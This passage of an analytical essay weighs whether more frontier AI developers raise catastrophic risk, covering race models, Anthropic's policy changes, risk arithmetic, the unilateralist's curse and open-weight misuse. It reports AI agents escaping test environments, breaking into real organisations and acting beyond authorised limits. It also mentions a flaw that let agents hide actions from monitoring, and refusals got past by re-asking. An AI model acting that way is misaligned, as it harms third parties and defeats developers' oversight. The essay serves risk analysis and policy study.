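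Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which successful strategies spread. One strategy was always safe, one was always unsafe, and two copied the opponent's last move, one after a safe opening and the other after an unsafe one. With strong selection for success, always playing unsafe did best when the maximum risk was 10%. Copying after an unsafe opening did best at 60%, and copying after a safe opening did best at 90%. The simulation matched the human players best when it contained much more randomness, which blurs these differences.

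Every race had exactly two players, so the results contain no direct evidence about the effect of an additional developer, or even about whether one rival is worse than none. A setback cost the winner their own earnings and harmed no one else, so the game had no hazard externality, and its players had more reason to be careful than a company that endangers others. The experiment tentatively suggests that the other side's conduct matters, since unsafe moves tended to follow unsafe moves and safe moves tended to follow safe ones.

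### Anthropic's promise to pause

Among the companies, Anthropic provides the clearest support for the race argument. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards if a model became capable of, for example, helping someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, so it might have had to stop. Williams and Freund describe this as a commitment to pause in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI.

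Anthropic gave up that commitment on 24 February 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company explained that the overall danger depends on every developer. If one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

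Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop if necessary and named its rivals as a cause. By its own account, it acted before the situation it feared had arisen. This fits the definition of a race to the bottom, in which each developer lowers its safety effort because its rivals might lower theirs.

Competition was not the only reason. In announcing the new policy, Anthropic (2026) said that its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. Some of the safeguards were also more than any single company could achieve. RAND, a research institute, had judged that the highest of its security standards for protecting model weights was not currently possible and would probably require help from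 national security agencies. These problems would have existed without any rivals. A company that wanted fewer constraints for commercial reasons would also have had a reason to cite its competitors.

The new policy still requires Anthropic to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It must also wait if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make that argument about their own. In that case, the delay lasts until Anthropic's protections are at least as good as theirs.

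The number of developers can affect whether these clauses apply. If Anthropic were well ahead and a single newcomer with weak safeguards caught up, Anthropic would lose its significant lead and could no longer show that all its competitors are careful, so neither clause would require it to wait. If Anthropic instead had several rivals, all of them careful, the second clause would still apply, provided that Anthropic could verify their precautions.

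### Developers that stopped anyway

OpenAI's conduct in the following months shows that a developer in a close race can still pause training. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, the company announced a two-week pause in some of the training of its latest models, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. During this pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes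 frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release to the public in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Reuters reported the decision in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

OpenAI's rival Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, during OpenAI's pause, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*. Anthropic also updated its strongest models, Mythos and Fable, in the months before December, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

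OpenAI therefore gave up time that a close competitor was using. This contradicts the crude version of the race argument, which holds that competition prevents any developer from stopping. A more careful version predicts only that a developer stops less often or more briefly than it would without rivals, and nobody can observe how long OpenAI would have stopped without them. Each of OpenAI's decisions also followed an incident or a bad test result. An AI system that escapes its restrictions threatens the company's own business, so OpenAI may have acted out of the same self-interested fear that restrains the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

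That explanation fits Anthropic's next decision less well. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that training of the next model would start in January instead of November. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that neither a safety incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted at least six more weeks to protect its weights better and strengthen its other safeguards, and it was moving more than 100 additional employees to that work. Amodei called the delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

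Nine months after giving up its promise to pause, Anthropic voluntarily slowed down. The new policy had always allowed this, and an April revision said explicitly that the company could pause whenever it saw fit (Anthropic 2026). But a company that can choose when to pause is likely to do so when the delay will hurt it least. OpenAI had recently lost time to its own pauses and had shelved a release, so the competitive disadvantage to Anthropic of waiting six weeks may have been unusually small. The episode shows that a leading developer will accept some delay without a rule, but not that it would accept a long one or stop while a rival was pulling ahead.

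### Whether good practice spreads

Anthropic hoped from the start that its policy would change its competitors' behaviour. It called this a "race to the top", in which developers have an incentive to strengthen their safeguards instead of weakening them. If that works, a careful developer does more good by staying in the race than by leaving it, because the others feel pressed to follow its example.

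Anthropic reported some success in its review of the policy's first two and a half years. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the original policy. Some companies later introduced filters against requests for help with biological weapons, similar to those Anthropic had built. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, and Anthropic says the voluntary policies helped inform such rules.

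The frameworks verifiably exist, but it is harder to know whether Anthropic caused them. Its evidence is that the others came soon afterwards, but companies facing the same dangers and public pressure might well write similar documents independently. A clearer case of copying, though only of a promise, came in September 2026, when Anthropic undertook to give outside evaluators a place inside the company. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would match it, ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*.

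In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay that announced the delay, Amodei argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. He says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This route to safety needs several developers, because a researcher who dislikes how a monopolist behaves has nowhere else to build frontier models.

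The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes this passage in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but doubts that it justifies Anthropic's strategy. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices even if those practices didn't influence their decision, so other companies may get a false idea of what recruits want. His larger objection is that by competing to build the most powerful AI, Anthropic encourages others to build faster as well as to copy its safeguards. He considers this a bad trade because he believes even the best available safeguards are inadequate. He adds that a developer could set a good example from second place, and would lose much of the benefit only if nobody imitates a company that is behind.

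Bad examples can spread the same way. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outside observers saw the February change as a broken commitment, and some concluded that every developer's safety promises were worthless. He asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep. The developer with the best reputation for caution may therefore do the most damage when it weakens its commitments, since its rivals can cite it as proof that the stricter standard was unrealistic.

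A developer can also copy a safety framework without putting its protections in place. METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, carried out a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems in 2026, more than two years after OpenAI first published a safety framework. The Straits Times reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since repaired everything affecting the safeguards on its production systems, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

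METR and Redwood examined only OpenAI, so their findings do not show that it is worse than its competitors. Anthropic says that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and Amodei considers that number representative of the industry, according to Mathur. The two companies' figures come from different kinds of search, so they cannot be used to rank the companies. To test the race to the top, outsiders would have to measure several developers by the same standard over several years and see whether the weaker ones moved towards the strongest. Written policies and self-reported repairs are not enough to show that.

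Anthropic's February 2026 policy contains a modest version of the idea. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, and could introduce it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it. It does not promise to delay a model to do so. This rule should help low-cost improvements spread, but it does not cover the expensive ones that the race argument is about.

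### What customers and courts reward

A developer may also take care because carelessness costs it money. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), by three researchers then at OpenAI, explains how this works in ordinary industries. Customers who know a product is unsafe refuse to buy it, or pay less for it. The maker loses its reputation, injured people sue, and governments respond with burdensome rules. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for many years therefore has good reason to invest in safety.

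Rivalry can strengthen some of these incentives. Customers who distrust one developer can punish it by switching to a rival. Askell and colleagues also question whether being first is always so valuable. A late entrant can use the leader's research and wait for clearer regulations, and some studies find that such advantages often outweigh those of going first. Where that is true, a race to the bottom is less likely.

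They add that AI companies might compete for years to stay ahead without any of them ever winning outright. Speed would still matter, especially if the gap between companies was small, but the reputation a company earned would also affect it as the competition continued. Most of the formal models leave this out because they assume the race ends with a single winner or a single disaster.

Anthropic's shares jumped in November on the news that it was delaying its next AI model, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. HuffPost Greece, citing the Financial Times, puts the rise at 8%. The rise counts against the assumption that investors always penalise a developer for slowing down, but a single day's trading is weak evidence. The company had been on the stock market for only 11 days, and its value had already fallen from $2 trillion on the first day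 to around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News.

All these incentives depend on people being able to tell safe products from unsafe ones. Askell and colleagues compare AI with aviation software, which passengers cannot inspect. AI is even harder to assess, because even experts struggle to explain why a neural network made a particular decision. Buyers who cannot see the difference will not pay more for safety, and developers that do not know how dangerous their own systems are will not spend the right amount on precautions.

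Companies also have less incentive to make a product safe when it can harm people other than the customer. Askell and colleagues use the example of a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as the people inside. Buyers have less reason to pay for pedestrians' safety than for their own, so the manufacturer will spend too little on protecting pedestrians unless a court or regulator makes it cover their losses.

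By this reasoning, competition between AI developers protects best against small accidents that hurt the user. A developer whose assistant deletes a company's files may lose that company's contract. Competition protects less well when an agent breaks into somebody else's computers, because the victim may have no contract to cancel. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and their recourse depends on the law and on publicity. Even the law is of little use against the largest accidents, because a developer cannot pay out more than it owns, and a catastrophe that killed most people would leave no customers or courts to hold it to account.

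A customer who intends to misuse a model prefers one with fewer safeguards. Askell and colleagues discuss facial recognition, which a buyer could use to suppress political speech. If the developer is not liable for that use and no rule forbids it, safeguards may cost the developer more than they bring in. Microsoft, which sold facial recognition technology, asked for regulation for this reason.

Customers and lawsuits are even less able to deter abuse by those in control, since a developer's leaders would no longer need to fear either once they gained enough power. A slow loss of human influence might produce no complaints at all, because each company that replaced its staff with AI systems would be getting what it paid for. Developers would also earn more the faster companies replaced their staff.

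## Accidents when there are more developers

A new developer can make accidents more likely even if none of its rivals becomes less careful, because it builds another system that could go wrong. It can also make accidents less likely, because its staff may notice a fault that everyone else has missed. We can separate these effects from those of racing by assuming that each developer takes the same care however many rivals it has.

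### How small risks add up

Suppose also that each developer has a 2% chance of causing a disaster over some period. The figure is only an illustration. If the failures are independent, trouble at one developer makes trouble at another neither more nor less likely, and the chance of at least one disaster among N developers is

1 − 0.98^N.

If each developer independently has a 2% chance of causing an accident, the chance of at least one accident is 9.6% with five developers and 63.6% with fifty. Each of the five would have to reduce its own risk to about 0.4% to bring the combined risk back to 2%.

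The result changes if the developers share weaknesses. In a correlated failure, several developers or systems fail at once, or in the same way, because of a shared cause, such as a flaw in a training method that everyone uses. If the correlation is perfect, all the developers fail or none do, and the chance of disaster stays at 2% however many there are. Real developers fall somewhere between independence and perfect correlation. If a shared cause accounted for half of each developer's 2%, the risk would be 5.9% for five developers and 40% for fifty.

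Correlation seems to reduce the danger only if one failure is as bad as five. Suppose the world could recover from one or two failures but not from three. With five independent developers, the chance of three or more failures is about 1 in 13,000, but with perfect correlation it is 1 in 50. People who worry about the 9.6% chance of at least one failure must therefore believe that a single failure could be beyond repair, which depends partly on whether other AI systems could restrain the one that went wrong.

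Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that failures may also spread together if essential institutions depend on the same models or infrastructure. More developers could reduce this risk if they use different methods and if banks and hospitals spread their business among them. Five companies that train similar models on similar data would offer much less protection.

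The calculation depends on the number of risky systems switched on, not the number of developers. One developer that switches on five systems, each with an independent 2% risk, faces the same 9.6% total risk as five developers with one system each. But the single developer could inspect the first system before deciding whether to switch on the second, whereas five separate developers don't make that decision jointly. A newcomer that hires its rivals' researchers and buys chips they would have used may add few or no systems to the total. Gan's two ways of counting hazard differ on this point.

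Some accidents require at least two developers. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) imagine that one group deploys a powerful system for managing machine learning. The system is safe only because it lacks some key ability. Around the same time, another group publishes an algorithm that supplies this ability. The system finds the algorithm, uses it and becomes impossible to stop, though neither group had built the combination or made it safe.

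The number of product combinations grows faster than the number of developers. Five products form 10 pairs, and fifty form 1,225. Nearly all of these pairs may be harmless, but someone has to check them. A single company could test its own products together before release, while separate companies may not know what the others are about to publish. Critch and Krueger therefore call for trusted assessments of what publicly available algorithms and hardware could do in combination.

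Theft can also lead to an accident, since a thief may run a stolen system without knowing that it is dangerous. Suppose attackers have a 50% chance of stealing the model of a single national project. If there were three projects, the attackers might have to divide their effort, reducing their chance of stealing each model to one in three. They would still have about a 70% chance of stealing at least one. But a single project would be a more valuable target and might attract more capable attackers, so merging the three might not make theft less likely.

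### How extra reviewers help

By the same arithmetic, having more reviewers can make a fault more likely to be found. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of finding it, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five independent reviewers will. If all five use the same tests and have the same blind spots, the chance stays at 30%.

To compare the two effects, suppose a system has a 2% chance of containing a fault that will cause a disaster unless somebody finds it first. Each developer has one review team, with a 30% chance of finding any fault it looks for, and a team that finds a fault always gets it repaired. The chance of at least one disaster is as follows.

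| Number of developers | Separate faults, each team checks its own system | Separate faults, every team checks every system | One fault shared by all, every team looks for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 6.8% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| 7 | 9.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |

If developers check only their own systems, each new developer adds risk. If they all check one another's, the risk rises at first and falls below that of a single developer only once there are about seven. Adding developers helps most clearly when they all share the same fault but look for it in different ways, because each new developer adds another chance of finding the fault without adding a new one.

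Frontier developers do not come close to checking every system. They keep their unreleased models and much of their research secret from their rivals, so some of the people best qualified to find faults cannot look for them.

Open weights let many more people study a model. With a closed model, outside researchers usually see only its answers, and the company can change or withdraw it during a study. With open weights, they can examine the model's internal workings, retrain it to see whether some bad behaviour appears, and repeat one another's experiments on exactly the same model, all without the developer's permission. Models trained in similar ways can share weaknesses, which makes correlated failure dangerous but also means that findings from open models may apply to closed ones.

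This research relies on open models, which trail the best closed ones by some months. If some dangerous behaviour appears only in the most capable models, it will appear first in closed models, where outsiders cannot study it.

Publishing weights also lets more people run a model without monitoring. Some researchers consider this a minor source of accidents, because a frontier developer should encounter any serious loss of control first, in a stronger model, and could warn everyone before open models caught up. But a warning would help only if, within a few months, the developer reported the problem, others agreed it was serious, and every company publishing comparable weights stopped. Even then, models already published would remain available, and somebody might later find a cheap way to make them more capable.

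A developer that shares only its safety findings gives rivals much of the benefit without creating new operators. Bostrom favoured this kind of openness.

### When the most optimistic developer decides

When more developers judge risks, they are more likely to find a fault, because only one of them has to notice it. It is also more likely that one of them will misjudge a risk, which is dangerous when a single mistake is enough to cause harm. If five developers have equally dangerous models and one publishes its weights, the other four achieve little by withholding theirs.

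Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse this problem. They imagine N agents, any one of whom can take some step that affects everybody. All of them want the best for the world, and each will act if the step seems to do more good than harm. Each agent's estimate equals the true value of the step plus a random error. If the step is in fact harmful and each agent has a probability p of mistaking it for a good one, the chance that somebody takes it is

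1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent then makes the mistake 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent makes it is about 50% with four agents, 58% with five and 97% with twenty. The agents underestimate the value as often as they overestimate it, but the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which tends to rise as the group grows. A majority vote would instead depend on the middle estimate, which tends to become more accurate with more agents.

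Agents who understand the unilateralist's curse can correct for it. An agent's decision matters only if all the others hold back, and their restraint is a reason to suspect that the step is harmful. In one version of the model, Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an agent's estimate of the step's value should be before it acts. A lone agent should act on any estimate above 0. With two agents the threshold is 0.54, and with four it is 1. By this reasoning, Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos gave any rival that had a similar model and favoured releasing it a reason to doubt its own judgment.

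Real developers may find that harder than the agents in the model do, since a release can bring them money and users. This motive makes each of them more likely to mistake a harmful release for a good one, which raises p. But the model also assumes that the step has the same value whoever takes it. That assumption fits publishing a dangerous discovery better than launching a company's own system, whose safety depends on who built it.

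A single developer can also block a plan that needs everyone's agreement. If a pause works only when every developer joins, and each independently has a 90% chance of joining, the pause succeeds 59% of the time with five developers and 35% with ten. Having more developers therefore makes a harmful release more likely and a voluntary pause harder to arrange, even if they all mean well.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, objects that people who acted without general approval have often done great good. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile alarm to be false. Bostrom and his co-authors concede that the historical record may favor such people. They suggest that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies may have suppressed independent action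 so strongly that the curse partly offset the suppression. The essay replies that the pressure to conform is still strong, and that people already understand the danger in areas that need special caution, such as weapons technology.

In AI, the harm from a lone actor's mistake depends on the action. A company or employee who wrongly warns of a fault wastes some time and perhaps delays a useful product, but a company that wrongly publishes a dangerous model cannot take it back. One could therefore want many independent judges who can raise an alarm but few who can make an irreversible release. The slogan "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally," from a reader's comment beneath the essay, expresses a similar idea.

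### Whether one good developer can make up for a bad one

People who want the United States to merge its AGI projects into one often compare each project to a draw from an urn that contains safe and dangerous AI systems. More projects mean more draws, and a dangerous system would do more harm than a safe one would do good. They argue that a safe AI would offer little protection if a rival built a dangerous one three months later, because destroying is easier than defending. Racing between projects increases the risk, but the argument does not depend on it.

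Their opponents reply that one responsible developer could change the outcome for everyone. It might discover a reliable way to control advanced AI and share it, or show by experiment that ordinary training produces systems that seek power. It might also prove that a careful company can compete, which would leave the others without an excuse for being less careful.

More developers could make a catastrophe more or less likely, depending on whether one failure is enough to cause it or one success is enough to prevent it. Suppose each project independently has a 40% chance of building an AI that does what its developers intend. With one project, the chance of catastrophe is 60%. With five, it is about 99% if any failure causes a catastrophe, but about 8% if any success prevents one.

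Supporters of a merger doubt that success would spread so easily. A method for controlling AI could be a valuable trade secret, and experimental evidence might be too ambiguous to persuade a company to stop. They add that if a government had to force the other companies to act on the evidence, control would be centralised anyway. But if a regulator set rules for five companies, there would still be five research programmes, each with its own chance of finding a solution. A successful developer might also use its trustworthy AI to test other developers' systems while keeping its method secret.

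Additional developers could help safety research today but become a serious danger as AI grows more capable, even if each one stays just as careful. While systems are too weak to cause irreparable harm, companies can learn from one another's failures, but a failure might leave nobody to learn from it once a single system could design a weapon capable of ending civilisation.

### What the breaches of 2026 revealed

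OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face was one of several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents entered outside systems during cybersecurity tests. These incidents are rare evidence of whether developers fail independently and whether they learn from one another.

The Hugging Face intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI noticed it only after it had ended and the FBI already knew about it, according to Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026). The agent also compromised a customer of the technology company Modal Labs.

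The news led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for signs that its Claude models had reached the internet when they should not have. It found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. Reuters reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed until Anthropic told them. On 5 August, six days after Anthropic published its findings, Meta disclosed a similar break-in by one of its models.

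The failures at Anthropic and Meta were not independent. Both companies had hired Irregular, a firm that runs cybersecurity tests, and in both cases a configuration error left a test environment connected to the internet. Pardesi and Dey (2026) report in *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company* that Irregular called the Meta case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. If the companies had used different testers, one firm's error could not have affected both, but each tester could have made its own mistake.

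Pardesi and Dey give a different cause for OpenAI's break-in, in which the agent used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of its test environment. Their account is not entirely consistent with The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, which lists OpenAI among the companies whose models reached the internet during Irregular's tests, though it may be referring to a separate OpenAI test. On either account, there were more companies involved than separate causes.

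Small risks can also add up inside one company. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's statement that the three incidents involved six runs, about one in every 23,500 it reviewed. A risk that small would be easy to miss in a few hundred tests. The six runs were not independent, since four affected the same organisation.

Anthropic's own incidents had gone unnoticed for up to three months, but it found them within weeks of learning from OpenAI's accident what to look for. In the arithmetic, each reviewer has a fixed chance of finding a fault, whereas here OpenAI's disclosure sharply raised Anthropic's chance. This is good evidence that warnings can pass between rivals, but weaker evidence that more developers reduce accidents, because without Anthropic and Meta there would have been fewer break-ins to discover.

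The warning also came too late to prevent the damage. It came because OpenAI's agent had attacked a company able to notice and respond, not because a rival had carried out an inspection. If the agent had attacked one of the organisations that never noticed Claude, Anthropic might have had no reason to check its records.

Irregular was well placed to warn several competitors at once because it worked for all of them. It said it had no open issues and was preparing advice on how to contain models during tests. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company would not say whether other clients had experienced the same problem. According to The Record, Irregular's later account of the incidents gave no total and added nothing to what the developers had already disclosed. A shared contractor can fix a fault for all its clients,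 but if it withholds the details, outsiders cannot tell how far the fault had spread.

Correcting one configuration error did not prevent further incidents. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had given the model internet access on purpose. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the European Union's institutions, counts 19 instances of unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It also describes how Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, reached outside resources through a badly configured test environment.

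By the end of August, every leading developer had strong reasons to check how it isolated its models. Yet the escape that led OpenAI to stop training its most capable models in September also began with a configuration error.

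## Misuse by outsiders when capability spreads

In the break-ins of 2026, AI agents attacked organisations that no human had chosen as targets. A criminal with an equally capable agent could choose its targets. Very few people want to cause mass harm, but the argument against wide access to such systems is that if enough people have a dangerous tool, some of them will want to, and one success may be enough for a catastrophe. A developer that has released a model's weights cannot take them back when the danger becomes clear.

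Suppose twenty million people can run such a model, and one in a million of them would use it to start an epidemic. If each of those twenty people has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18%. If two hundred million people can run the model, the chance rises to 87%. These figures are invented, but they show how the risk can be high even when most people are good.

This argument applies best to open weights, out of the five kinds of participation. Another frontier developer adds to the danger if it publishes its weights, guards them badly, or sells access to people its rivals would turn away.

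### Who could do harm, and who would

Someone who has a model's weights may still be unable to run it at scale. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that large-scale use takes specialised computers that most people cannot afford, usually housed in big data centres. A government could therefore cut off the computing power even after the weights had spread. They warn that networks of volunteers' computers might one day remove this means of control.

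A single attack may need very little computing power, however. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated the cost of one long attempt at a simulated attack on a company network. It was about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.6. At those prices, the cost of computing may limit how many attacks someone can run at once, but it does little to protect any one victim.

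Helen Toner of CSET accepts that enough people want to cause mass harm that somebody will try, but she is less sure that they will succeed. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she recalled people telling her how easily someone could poison a city's water from a dump truck, or build a bomb from goods sold past airport security. She found both examples encouraging because, as far as she knew, nobody had done either. Intelligence agencies watch terrorist groups, and suppliers can check who is ordering dangerous materials.

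The record of bioterrorism is similar. Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten that the median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of such attacks by non-state groups is zero. Most of the classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, do not spread from person to person. But this record is reassuring only if AI doesn't make attackers more competent. If past attacks failed because the attackers lacked skill, a model that supplies that skill would make future attacks more likely to succeed.

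The premise that one successful attack is enough holds for a contagious pathogen, which keeps spreading after the attacker stops, but it seldom holds for hacking. As Alexander observes, criminals already hack hundreds of people every day, and society continues to function.

Nobody seriously disputes that releasing a model's weights is permanent, or that users can then remove its safeguards. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, AISI's testers did not need to remove anything, because asking again a few times got past the refusals. After a release, the developer can no longer monitor or ban users, so oversight depends on users being open about what they do, and CSET notes that criminals will not be open.

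The developer of a closed model can withdraw it, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026. An export-control order had restricted access to them by nationality. Anthropic could not practically enforce that on a shared cloud service, so it switched both off worldwide, according to The Next Web.

### What a release adds to existing tools

A new model adds little danger if people could already do most of the same harm without it. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools make possible. Estimating it means comparing attackers who have the model with attackers who have only older tools, and allowing for any help the release gives defenders. Kryś and colleagues recommend this approach for models that many people train together, and suggest that governments may not need to intervene if such models lag far behind the frontier and good enough defences exist.

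Anthropic used similar reasoning against the June order, saying that the capability that prompted the restriction was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If so, the order took the models away from honest users while leaving criminals with nearly equivalent ones.

Marginal risk is a less reliable guide when there are many developers, because people judge each release against existing tools, which include the earlier releases. Suppose ten developers publish models in turn, and each model raises an attacker's chance of success by 10% over the one before. Each release looks almost harmless, but together they multiply the chance by 2.6. However, once one developer has published a dangerous model, nine others can publish equally strong ones and add almost no risk. An additional developer therefore matters most if it is the first to publish a given capability. As the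 number of developers grows, the unilateralist's curse makes it more likely that one of them will publish a capability the others would withhold.

### Novices in a laboratory

The best public measurement of marginal risk in biology comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, who spent up to 39 four-hour sessions from June to August 2025 trying to teach themselves skills involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. Nobody taught the participants laboratory techniques or told them which materials to pick.

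The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.759), so AI gave no detectable help on this measure.

There were signs of a smaller benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success in a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from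 a chance about a quarter lower to one more than twice as high.

These modest results contrast with how well AI models answer scientific questions. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, puts AI up to 60% above its expert baseline on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology. In the laboratory, the models often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show physical technique. Novices may also miss wrong answers or not know what to ask next.

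The trial was too small to rule out an important effect. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would. But a determined attacker might use AI more skilfully than participants who had received four hours of training, 40% of whom never showed the models a picture of their work. The researchers warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, and newer models are much more capable.

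The trial also does not cover everyone who might misuse a model. Toner distinguishes a novice who recreates a known disease from an expert who designs something worse. An expert already has the practical skills and can recognise a bad answer, so the obstacles that held back these participants may not hold back the expert.

Even a modest benefit to each attacker could matter if many people try. Suppose the twenty attackers in the earlier example each have a 1% chance of success without AI, which makes the chance of at least one success 18%. If AI multiplied each attacker's chance by 1.4, the combined chance would rise to 25%, and if it multiplied each chance by 2.62, the combined chance would rise to 41%. Nobody knows whether the ratios from the trial would apply to a real attack, but the danger to the public depends on how many people AI helps as well as how much it helps each of them.

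### Open models in simulated cyberattacks

AI can carry out a cyberattack without depending on a novice's manual skill, so tests of the model alone are more informative than they are in biology. On 70 short hacking tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a longer test, models attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

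In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested a stronger Chinese model, Kimi K3. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. In a separate test with 41 known flaws in software used by the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run code of its choice, the most serious outcome. The best models gained that ability for 20 of the flaws on average.

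According to the joint evaluation, Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone gave it network access. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result does not imply that the model could successfully attack a well-protected bank.

Four closed American models that were already public had completed the same simulation, but the testers had switched off those models' safeguards, which an ordinary criminal cannot do. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and its developer, Moonshot AI, has since published its weights, as TechInformed confirms. The marginal risk of releasing Kimi K3 therefore depends on how much more an attacker can do with an unrestricted copy than with a stronger model that may refuse the request, or whose provider may report or ban the attacker. Open release can make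 attacks easier even when the open model is well behind the frontier.

### The adaptation window

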